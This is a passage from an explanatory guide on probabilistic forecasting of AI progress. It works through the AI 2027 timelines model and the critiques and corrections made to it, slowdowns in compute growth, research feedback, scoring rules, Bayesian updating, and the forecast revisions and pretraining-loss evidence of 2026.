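Lifland's 80% interval for the required time horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years, a factor of 15,000. That interval spreads the arrival date over more than five years on the exponential branch, but only 13 months on the superexponential branch. Nearly half the runs follow the superexponential branch, where most of the doubt about the threshold has little effect on the arrival date, so the width of the input interval alone is a poor guide to the uncertainty in the forecast.

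The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last matters far more. At 5%, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months, and at 15%, after 30.

### The critique and the corrections

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticised the model at length. One complaint was that the 10% was the same in every run. That number determined the end date of the superexponential branch, but the original model varied it not at all, while using wide distributions for inputs that hardly affected the branch.

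By then, after comments from another reader, Peter Johnson, Lifland had prepared an update that replaced the single 10% value with a distribution. Lifland and Jurkovic report that this moved the median date by about one month. Changing the model so that software progress gets harder as it accumulates moved the median by 13 months. The comparison is a little unfair to the critics, since a wider input distribution can change the shares of early and late dates without moving the median. Each figure also comes from only 5,000 runs, so a one-month effect is barely distinguishable from noise.

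titotal also described a test in which a reader started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely arrival date was still in 2026. As the table shows, a start 60 billion times lower costs the exponential branch more than 13 years and the superexponential branch eight months.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) accepts the arithmetic but argues that the test changes one input when it should change two. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much less capable AI should also have a much longer doubling time. It proposes sliding the whole curve to the right, so that the doubling time is again 4.5 months when the time horizon reaches 15 minutes. The first doubling from 15 nanoseconds then takes about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes takes about 160 years.

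That answer works well for a hypothetical weaker AI, but it doesn't cover a measurement error. If METR had overestimated the time horizon of current systems, the observed doubling time would still be 4.5 months and the superexponential branch would give nearly the same date.

The two sides also disagreed about whether growth should be superexponential. The group's main argument starts from the definition of a time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people. An AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If reaching that point takes only a finite amount of effective compute, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. On reflection, the group thought it should have given superexponential growth a probability of more than 45%.

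But this argument supports a family of curves rather than the specific one in the code. titotal fitted two three-parameter superexponential curves to METR's data and found almost no difference in fit. By 2030, one curve had reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The group agreed that many curves fit the past data. Lifland estimated how hard each doubling should be before checking what his estimates implied, and concluded that the chosen function was too aggressive at short time horizons relative to long ones. The group kept the function for its next model, with a typical shortening of 8%, because no equally simple function did better.

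Running the model backwards, titotal found that it implied research in 2022 had gone more slowly than it would have without any AI, which makes no sense. The cause was a bug in how the code interpolated the speed-up from AI between 1.1 at present and 8.5 at the superhuman coder. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives a halfway value of 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87, but the code interpolated the full speed-up and got √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Fixing the bug moved the median nine months later.

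With Lifland's inputs, all the corrections together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the share by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The corrected median was well within the original 80% interval, which ran from October 2025 to 2039, but the width of that interval didn't help anyone who relied on the 55% figure.

The rebuild of December 2025 moved the dates further. With every input at its median, the old model gave January 2027 for the superexponential branch and September 2028 for the exponential one, while the new model gave December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says this shift of three to five years exceeded the effect of new evidence. About three of the five years came from the form of the model rather than its inputs. The new model gave a 9% chance of a superhuman coder before the old model's median date.

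A better-argued structure does not necessarily give a more accurate date, and the acceleration of 2026 has since moved the group's forecasts earlier again. Some structural changes also make little difference. In mid-2026 Lifland and colleagues added evidence from revenue and from how much AI helps programmers, and their dates became only slightly earlier. This made them somewhat more confident, which is reasonable because different evidence led to nearly the same dates.

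### Change the equations in a small model

The running example makes it easy to compare changes of form with changes of width. Each row of the table changes only one thing in the original model.

| Version | Above in year 15 | Above in year 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, volatility 0.5 | 9.8% | 84% |
| Volatility 1.0 | 26% | 69% |
| Growth of compute halves after year 8 | 3.3% | 49% |
| Growth of compute and algorithms halves after year 8 | 1.4% | 24% |
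| Algorithmic progress stops after 3 OOM | 9.8% | 58% |
| Growth rises by 0.05 OOM a year per OOM gained | 61% | 99.7% |
| 5% chance each year that drift halves for good | 5.4% | 46% |
| 5% chance each year that drift doubles for good | 45% | 95% |

Most of these take a line or two of code:

```
slowdown:  if year > 8: rate = 0.25
ceiling:   algorithms = min(0.2 * year, 3)
feedback:  x = x + rate + 0.05 * x + shock
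shift:     if not shifted and random() < 0.05:
               rate = 2 * rate
               shifted = true
```

Ceilings have no effect until growth gets near them, so a test that covers only early dates will miss them. In the example, algorithmic gains add 0.2 OOM a year and end in year 15. If the ceilings on compute and algorithms together allowed only 9 OOM, no run would reach the threshold. When the ceilings vary between runs, the outcome share can never exceed the proportion of runs whose ceilings are high enough.

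Algorithmic progress could soon reach published ceilings. Epoch AI's Direct Approach gives an 80% interval of 2.2 to 12 orders of magnitude (OOM) for the limit on this progress. At 0.55 OOM a year, algorithms would reach the low end in four years and the high end in about 22.

### When compute growth slows

If compute growth halved but algorithms kept improving at their old pace, the example's drift would be 0.35 OOM a year, and 49% of runs would be above the threshold in year 25. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, the drift would be 0.25 OOM a year and the share would be 24%. Assuming that the two trends are independent therefore roughly doubles the share of runs above the threshold.

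Whitfill and colleagues give a reason to expect the two to slow together. In their model, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ/A^β

where A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the computing power for experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. This growth rate can stay steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so that A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. If experiments and training each get a fixed share of all research compute, A grows in proportion to total compute. So does the time horizon, and halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth of both.

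They applied this to OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. With this slowdown, AI that completes one-month tasks at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the growth needed to reach them falls in the slow period. In the running example, the median run reaches 4 OOM in year 8 with or without the slowdown. With the slowdown, it reaches 6 OOM four years later than it otherwise would, and 10 OOM twelve years later. A slowdown can therefore greatly change a forecast's late percentiles while barely changing the early ones.

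Whitfill and colleagues tested how the result depends on the model. Adding human researchers, whose numbers need not grow more slowly, makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. The result is much more sensitive to diminishing returns to compute. Their data show some weak signs of these, and allowing for them lengthens the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

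The timing of a slowdown needs its own distribution. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the growth of compute would halve from 2029 in every run. In the running example, the share in year 25 is 14% if drift halves after year 4 and 54% if it halves after year 16. A fixed date also concentrates arrivals just before it, which can make one year look much more likely than the evidence warrants.

### Feedback from automated research

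The assumption about experiments also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve software faster and faster without more computing power. In the model from Whitfill and colleagues, extra researchers of any kind don't speed up algorithmic progress, because computing power is its only input. The AI Futures Project instead lets AI labour speed up research, within limits that depend on computing power. The same run can't use both assumptions.

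In the running example, a little feedback changes the forecast more than doubling the volatility does. If growth rises by 0.05 OOM a year for every OOM gained, it increases from 0.5 OOM a year to 1.0 by the time effective compute reaches the threshold. The median run gets there in just over 14 years instead of 20. Feedback also widens the spread, because early positive shocks raise later growth. With shocks of the same size, the standard deviation at year 15 is 2.8 OOM rather than 1.9.

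A forecaster can test this part of a published model by rerunning the model with the feedback switched off. When titotal compared simulations of the more complex AI 2027 method with and without research speed-ups, Lifland's median was about four years later without them. The most likely year hardly changed, so comparing only the peaks would not have revealed the effect.

Whether feedback leads to an explosion depends on whether the same series as before has a finite sum. In the AI 2027 model, with median inputs, each doubling of research speed after the superhuman coder took about 0.7 times as long as the last, so the whole series would take about 3.3 times as long as the first doubling. In the median case of the December 2025 model, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last if AI's research judgement is the only thing improving, so the series has no finite sum. Changing an input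 can therefore change whether the median run leads to an explosion.

### Sudden shifts and extreme shocks

A constant growth rate and a rate that drifts a little each year both leave out abrupt changes, such as a new training method or an export ban. With a 5% yearly chance of an abrupt shift, 54% of runs have had theirs by year 15. If the shift doubles the drift, the share of runs above the threshold in that year rises from 9.8% to 45%. If it halves the drift, the share falls only to 5.4%, since most runs would have missed the threshold without a shift. By year 25, halving the drift has the larger effect.

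When a trend speeds up, it is hard to tell at first whether its growth rate has shifted or will keep rising. METR's time horizon had grown faster since 2024, and in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* Kokotajlo considered whether this was the start of superexponential growth. He thought the cause was more likely temporary, because companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and could not keep increasing it at that pace. He also noted that other benchmarks had sped up, though nobody expected superexponential growth on those. The few data points were compatible with a lasting new rate, a temporary boost or an accelerating curve, and each implies a different forecast.

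Heavy-tailed shocks are another alternative. A Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom can have the same standard deviation as a normal distribution but produces extreme years far more often. With a standard deviation of 0.5 OOM, a shock of more than 2 OOM happens about 3 times in 1,000 years under the t distribution, compared with about 3 times in 100,000 years under the normal.

Heavy-tailed shocks make little difference over a long forecast. By year 15, 8.1% of runs are above the threshold, slightly fewer than the 9.8% with normal shocks, because a heavy-tailed distribution with the same variance also has more quiet years. The difference is much larger early on. In year 5, about one run in 100 billion is above the threshold with normal shocks, compared with a few in 10,000 with heavy-tailed shocks. Estimates of the chance of a very early arrival should therefore test both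 distributions, though neither figure is reliable, because a short record is not enough to estimate how often a once-in-300-years shock occurs.

### Explosive growth with estimated shocks

The AI 2027 curve has no yearly shocks, and the running example has shocks but no explosion. David Roodman combined the two in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. He modelled gross world product since 10,000 BCE. The explosive part of his equation is

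dY/dt = sY^(1 + B)

where Y is output and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, the growth rate rises with output, and each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, so output becomes infinite at a finite date. The superexponential branch of AI 2027 follows this equation exactly, with the time horizon in place of output and a B of 0.15.

Roodman estimated both the size of the random shocks and the strength of the acceleration from the historical record. Each simulated path therefore explodes at its own date, and the median is 2047. He did not expect output to become infinite, and took the result as a sign that long-run growth is unstable.

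Estimating a variance from data is better than guessing it, but it doesn't validate the equation. Roodman found that growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than his model predicted from earlier data, and that growth in recent decades has been slower than predicted. Long runs of errors in one direction suggest that the model's form is missing something, such as persistent shocks.

Adding shocks to the AI 2027 curve would not have fixed it either. Suppose the length of each doubling varies independently, with a standard deviation of half its expected length. The date at which the curve reaches infinity then has a standard deviation of only about five months, because longer and shorter doublings mostly offset each other. Lifland's range of 2.5 to 9 months for the initial doubling time already puts that date anywhere from 25 to 90 months away.

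### Combine rival structures

A modeller who can't choose between two forms can draw one at random in each run, as Lifland and Jurkovic did. The resulting share is the average of the separate shares, weighted by the plausibility of each form. With equal weights on constant drift and on drift that halves after year 8, the share in year 25 is 54%. This kind of number suits someone who has to place a single bet.

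Combining model forms requires guessing a weight for each, and the result can be very sensitive to those guesses. With all inputs at their central values, the superexponential AI 2027 curve takes 37 months to reach a required time horizon of ten years, and the exponential curve takes 73. The median is 73 months if the superexponential curve has a weight of 45%, but 37 months if it has a weight of 51%. Random inputs smooth out this jump, but a median that falls between two clusters of dates still depends heavily on the weights.

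Data can update the weights only where the forms give different values for the past. Weights may also need to change within a run. In his May 2025 update, Lifland replaced the fixed 45% chance of superexponential growth with a 25% chance that growth is superexponential from the start, plus a chance of becoming superexponential later that rises as the time horizon lengthens. This moved the simpler method's median forecast five months later.

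The alternative is to report each form as a separate scenario. Whitfill and colleagues do this with a web tool where users enter a path for compute and get the matching path for the time horizon. Readers can see how each assumption changes the forecast, and nobody has to invent weights for the forms. But someone making a decision still needs those weights and will supply them privately. The number of scenarios also grows quickly, since three yes-or-no choices about form produce eight scenarios.

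A vivid scenario can also distract readers from the rest of the forecast. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers reported that the group had been confident of a milestone in 2027. They then overstated how far the group's views had moved by comparing 2027, which had been the most likely single year, with a later median.

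Judgement can cover possibilities that nobody knows how to model. In April 2025, Lifland's medians from the two AI 2027 methods were 2027 and 2028, but he published a median of 2030, partly because the framework might be poor or leave out important factors. By January 2026 he was adjusting the new model's medians in both directions, putting automated coding a year and a half later and AI that matches top experts at nearly everything a year and a half earlier.

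Nobody else can rerun such an adjustment, and it may count the same worry twice if the modeller has already widened an input to account for that worry. People also adjust differently. In the original AI 2027 forecast, overall medians for the superhuman coder were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for a group of three professional forecasters. If modellers publish the share for each form, the weights and the final adjustment separately, a reader can replace any one of them without rejecting the rest.

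## Compare forecasts with events and revise them

A model that forecasts 30 years ahead also implies growth rates for next year, so a modeller can start checking it almost immediately. Some checks are far more informative than others, and when a result differs from the forecast, the modeller has to decide which input to change.

### Coverage and proper scores

The simplest check is coverage, the proportion of a forecaster's intervals that contain the true value. Over many forecasts, 80% intervals should have a coverage of about 80%. With only 20 independent forecasts, the standard error of coverage is √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or about 9 percentage points, so a coverage of 65% could still be due to chance.

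Coverage is also easy to game. Someone who gives an absurdly wide interval four times out of five, and an absurdly narrow one the fifth time, will hit the 80% target exactly. The interval score prevents this by penalizing width. For an 80% interval, the score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome fell outside the interval, and lower is better. The table gives scores for next year's growth in the running example, where drift is 0.5 OOM a year, if effective compute actually grows by 1.0 OOM.

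| Volatility (OOM) | 80% interval for growth | Width | Missed by | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | −0.14 to 1.14 | 1.28 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | −0.78 to 1.78 | 2.56 | 0 | 2.6 |

For a yes-or-no event, the usual choice is the Brier score, (p − outcome)², where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is q but reports p expects a score of

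q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p = q. A rule that rewards honesty in this way is called proper. The plain distance between p and the outcome is not proper, because someone who believes 30% would do best by reporting 0%.

Another proper rule, the log score, is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If effective compute is above the threshold in year 15, a modeller who guessed a volatility of 1.0 and gave that outcome a 26% chance scores 1.3, while one who guessed 0.2 and gave it a 0.06% chance scores 7.4.

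### Test yearly growth

Suppose two modellers agree on the drift, but one guesses a volatility of 0.5 and the other 1.0. The first finds 97% of runs above the threshold in year 30, and the second finds 82%. If effective compute is above the threshold by then, the result favours the first modeller by only 97 to 82, or about 1.2 to 1, which is very weak evidence about which guess is better, even after 30 years.

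The yearly changes along the way are much more informative. If the true volatility is 0.5, a typical year's change favours 0.5 over 1.0 by about 1.4 to 1. These ratios multiply, so eight years of changes favour 0.5 by about 13 to 1 and thirty years by about 14,000 to 1. Testing spending, chip performance and algorithmic progress separately also helps, since errors in two of them can cancel in the total.

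It helps to forecast quantities whose growth is well measured, even if their level isn't. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of the time horizon changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons themselves were much less certain, and one plausible systematic error would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forecast of the yearly growth rate is therefore easier to test than a forecast that the time horizon will pass some number of hours.

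Even the growth rate of the time horizon depends on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time people take to do them rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder beyond that. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The time horizon could grow quickly for a while because AI is moving through the 2-to-30-minute range.

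Good scores on past data also don't show which trend to extend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four models to the time-horizon data. They fit about equally well, with nearly identical calibration, but give very different forecasts. To test whether AI capabilities had accelerated, Epoch AI fitted seven curves, including a straight line, a line with a break and an exponential. Forecasters can at least start to eliminate some curves by recording what each predicts for next year and comparing that with what happens.

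### Update the volatility

In the two-level simulation, volatilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 were equally likely. Now suppose effective compute grows by 1.0 OOM in the first year, 0.5 more than the drift. Bayes' rule multiplies each volatility's weight by the probability density that it gives to growth of 1.0, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The density is

φ((1.0 − 0.5)/σ)/σ

where φ is again the height of the standard normal curve.

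| Volatility (OOM) | Weight before | Density at 1.0 OOM | Weight after | Share above in year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 0.09 | 9% | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.48 | 52% | 9.8% |
| 1.0 | 33% | 0.35 | 38% | 26% |

The averaged share rises from 12% to 15%. The lowest volatility loses most of its weight because such a year would be a 2.5-standard-deviation event under it. The highest volatility gains only a little weight because it spreads its probability over a wide range of outcomes, including far more extreme ones.

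This calculation leaves out the growth in effective compute so far. Effective compute now has to grow by another 9 OOM in 14 years, which would raise the share from 12% to 15% with the old weights. With the new weights, the share is 19%.

An uneventful year, with growth of exactly 0.5 OOM, would have changed the weights even more, to 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. The averaged share would have fallen from 12% to 6%. One data point would have had such a large effect mostly because the equal weights contained so little information.

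### Or raise the drift

The update above assumed that the modeller knew the drift. Suppose instead that the volatility is known to be 0.5 and the growth rate has a rate uncertainty of 0.2. The new estimate of the rate moves part of the way from the old one towards the observed growth:

new rate = 0.5 + (1.0 − 0.5) × s²/(s² + σ²)

With a rate uncertainty s of 0.2 and a volatility σ of 0.5, the fraction is 0.04/0.29, or 14%, and the rate rises to 0.57. The share above the threshold in year 15 rises from 24% to 33%, again without counting the growth already gained.

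A second modeller could swap the two widths, using a rate uncertainty of 0.5 and a volatility of 0.2. The fraction is then 86%, the rate rises to 0.93, and the share goes from 37% to 91%.

The first year's growth can't show which modeller is right. Both gave it a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.29, so any given result was as likely under one model as under the other. Their reactions differ only because they split that variance differently beforehand.

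The two modellers now disagree about the second year. The first expects growth of 0.57 OOM, give or take 0.53, and the second expects 0.93, give or take 0.27. Another year of 1.0 OOM would favour the second modeller's forecast by 2.6 to 1, and a return to 0.5 would favour the first's by 1.8 to 1. A modeller who decides how to respond to each result before the data arrive is less likely to choose whichever explanation is convenient.

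### Three revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026. Two revisions were about automated coding, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The third was mainly about a harder milestone, an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers, so the forecast dates don't form a single series.

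| Revision | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Automated coding | Late 2029 to mid 2028 | Early 2032 to mid 2030 | Data and inputs |
| August | Automated coding | Mid 2028 to November 2027 | Mid 2030 to January 2030 | Method |
| November | Replacing human researchers | End of 2028 to 2027 | Later date to 2027 | Data |

In April, AI Futures Project shortened its doubling time in response to an updated version of METR's time horizon and results for three recent models. Kokotajlo went from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that automated coding requires from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. That change was a judgement about the threshold rather than a measurement of growth. With a constant doubling time, it would bring his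 date for automated coding forward by 1.6 doublings, or about six of the 18 months by which his median moved.

In August, Lifland and colleagues set the threshold in a new way, starting from how much AI speeds up programmers. In Kokotajlo's simplest version, the speed-up is now 2-fold, the part above 1 doubles every five months, and automated coding needs a 20-fold speed-up. That part must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts automated coding in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff imply a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would move the date to November 2027.

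The three authors' 80% intervals differed far more at the late end than the early one. Their 10th percentiles for automated coding fell between January and June 2027, while their 90th percentiles were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. If automated coding arrives in 2028, all three intervals will contain it, so coverage alone won't distinguish them, but the interval score would favour Kokotajlo's narrower interval by decades. If it arrives in 2035, only Kokotajlo's interval will have missed it.

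The November revision followed an assessment by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues derived the 1.7-fold speed-up that had been so unlikely under their model. All the authors now expect an AI that can replace human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, an AI will beat top experts at virtually everything.

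Filtering the model's runs to match a 1.7-fold speed-up treats that figure as known, but METR wouldn't have been surprised if total progress had been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI's share of that increase, measured on a logarithmic scale, is the same across the range, the speed-up from AI could be between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold.

The more a forecaster trusted the model, the less such a noisy estimate should move the forecast. For illustration, suppose the model's distribution for the speed-up was lognormal, with a median of 1.3 and a 4% chance of exceeding 1.7, and that the estimate's range of 1.2 to 2.4 is an 80% interval. Combining the two gives a speed-up of about 1.4. Someone who trusted the model would therefore revise only modestly, and the larger revision makes sense only if the model was wrong. The group looked for a fault in the model but reached no strong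 conclusions.

Outsiders can't check the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

A recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) proposes that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a single speed-up, from the same cause. In this account, progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason, and doubled in speed at Anthropic in late 2025. Coding agents needn't explain the later speed-up, and progress would continue at the faster rate without accelerating further. This weakens the case for a runaway process more than it weakens the forecast dates, because the AI Futures Project's linear extrapolation of the recent pace still reaches the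 researcher milestone by the end of 2027.

All three revisions moved the dates earlier. Forecasters who use all their information shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because their current forecast should already include any change they expect. But three revisions would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance, so these are weak evidence of bias, especially as the December 2025 rebuild had moved the dates later.

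### Grade the scenario and the forecasters

*AI 2027* described one future rather than a distribution, so coverage doesn't apply to it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) instead calculated in February 2026 that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%.

The scenario starts in April 2025 and reaches full coding automation 21 months later, at the start of 2027. At 65% of that pace, full coding automation would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027. At 90%, it would arrive in March 2027.

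The grade depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. It also depends on which curve is used for comparison, because the one the group originally published was drawn incorrectly. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve.

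The grade most relevant to a compute forecast is the one for the largest training run. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that, a year after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, though they stress that the uncertainty is extremely wide because companies disclose so little. The trend of fivefold growth a year implies a gain of 0.7 OOM over that time, so a year without growth would be a large negative shock, but a modeller should update less on this year than on one with reliable figures.

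Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider group's forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July. Experts underestimated progress less, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

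Three of five formal forecasts by Todd fell within his intervals, and the other two underestimated the pace of progress. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. If these were 80% intervals, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about 26% of the time. The forecasts also all depend on the overall pace of AI progress, so they amount to fewer than five independent tests.

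Scoring forecasts before their deadline also makes them look too slow more often than too fast. A prediction for the end of 2026 can be proved too slow by September, but nobody can be sure that it was too fast until the year is over. The results for some of Todd's forecasts, including his forecast of $225 billion in revenue, could still change. But early scoring doesn't explain an error as large as the one on FrontierMath.

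Todd's clearest failure was giving AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by December 2027. It did so in September 2026. His forecast gets a Brier score of 0.86 and a log score of 2.7, both worse than the 0.25 and 0.69 that a 50% forecast would have received. He was still much closer than the AI researchers in a December 2024 survey, whose median date was about 2054.

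He explains that his forecasts were slow because in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and he often predicted a value halfway between that trend and the earlier one. A narrow interval around that midpoint misses whichever trend continues. A mixture that weights each trend separately would have had a larger variance and put more probability on what happened.

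### Loss that suddenly falls faster

In November 2026 OpenAI released an unusually direct record of progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

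According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce major results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to 13 models for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This ratio is sensitive to the earlier slope because that slope is so small. If it were 0.039, the ratio would be four, and if it were 0.016, the ratio would be about ten. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of roughly four to ten,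 depending on how one fits the trend.

A model with constant growth cannot produce such a break. In the usual scaling laws, each OOM of effective compute removes a fixed fraction of the loss that further training could still remove, so steady growth makes loss fall more and more slowly. If loss starts falling seven times as fast, the growth rate of effective compute must have risen more than sevenfold. If effective compute was growing by 1 OOM a year before, it would now be growing by more than 7 OOM, or ten-million-fold, a year, which is hard to believe as a lasting rate.

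A more plausible explanation is that the earlier period was unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and spare computing power all at once. The two fitted lines give an average fall of about 0.05 a year over the four years, so the recent rate is only about three times the average.

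In the small simulation's terms, gw's reading is a temporary deviation from a trend followed by a catch-up, rather than a permanent shock or a new drift. Choosing among these interpretations affects the forecast more than choosing any plausible width. Suppose effective compute in the running example gains 1.5 OOM in the first year. If growth then returns to 0.5 OOM a year, with a volatility of 0.5, 21% of runs are above the threshold in year 15. Doubling the volatility raises that share to 34%. If the drift has instead risen permanently to 1.0, the share is 99.8%.

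Other companies' records could help. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR sees a less clear acceleration in that curve, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026. That fits the idea that OpenAI was catching up, though both companies may also have sped up.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates from 19 openly available models that capability at the same loss rose by 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That is about half as much as the best open models gained overall. Techkoll reports that METR finds no break in that index to match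 the one in OpenAI's loss. A forecaster who multiplied the drift of effective compute by seven would therefore be treating one input to progress as the total.

The growth rate of a total can also change when each of its parts grows at a constant rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an 8-fold annual rate in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. A model would produce this acceleration if it drew a constant rate for each company, but not if it drew one constant rate for the total.

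OpenAI's record offers a quick test. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the rate since February, but in nearly three years at the earlier rate.

### Count the models above 10^25 FLOP

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of publicly released AI models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in the EU's AI Act. People can count these models, and in April 2025 there were about 30. Kumar and Manning expect 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306.

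Counts made before the final one can also help test the forecast. If the number of models grows from 30 by a constant factor each year, the median forecast implies about 64 models in December 2026, and the ends of the interval imply about 52 and 83. A count outside that range would be an early sign that the forecast may be wrong, although some of the difference could come from how people estimate undisclosed training compute.

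One input to the forecast, the yearly growth in computation used for AI, is already open to question. Kumar and Manning combine two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, giving the lower one three times the weight. This produces a median of 4.1, to which they add normal noise with an assumed standard deviation of 0.5. They calculated the 6.3-fold rate from actual models between 2017 and 2023, but it is more than four standard deviations above the median, so the simulation almost never draws a rate that high. Picking one of the two estimates at random, with the same weights, would give a standard deviation of about 1.3.

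Even this intermediate quantity is hard to test against newer data. Epoch AI's January 2026 figure is that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. That is growth of 3.3-fold a year, which is 1.6 of Kumar and Manning's standard deviations below their median. But the 3.4-fold estimate assumes that the proportion of capacity in use also grows 1.5-fold a year. Multiplying 3.3 by 1.5 gives 4.9, which is 1.6 standard deviations above the median.
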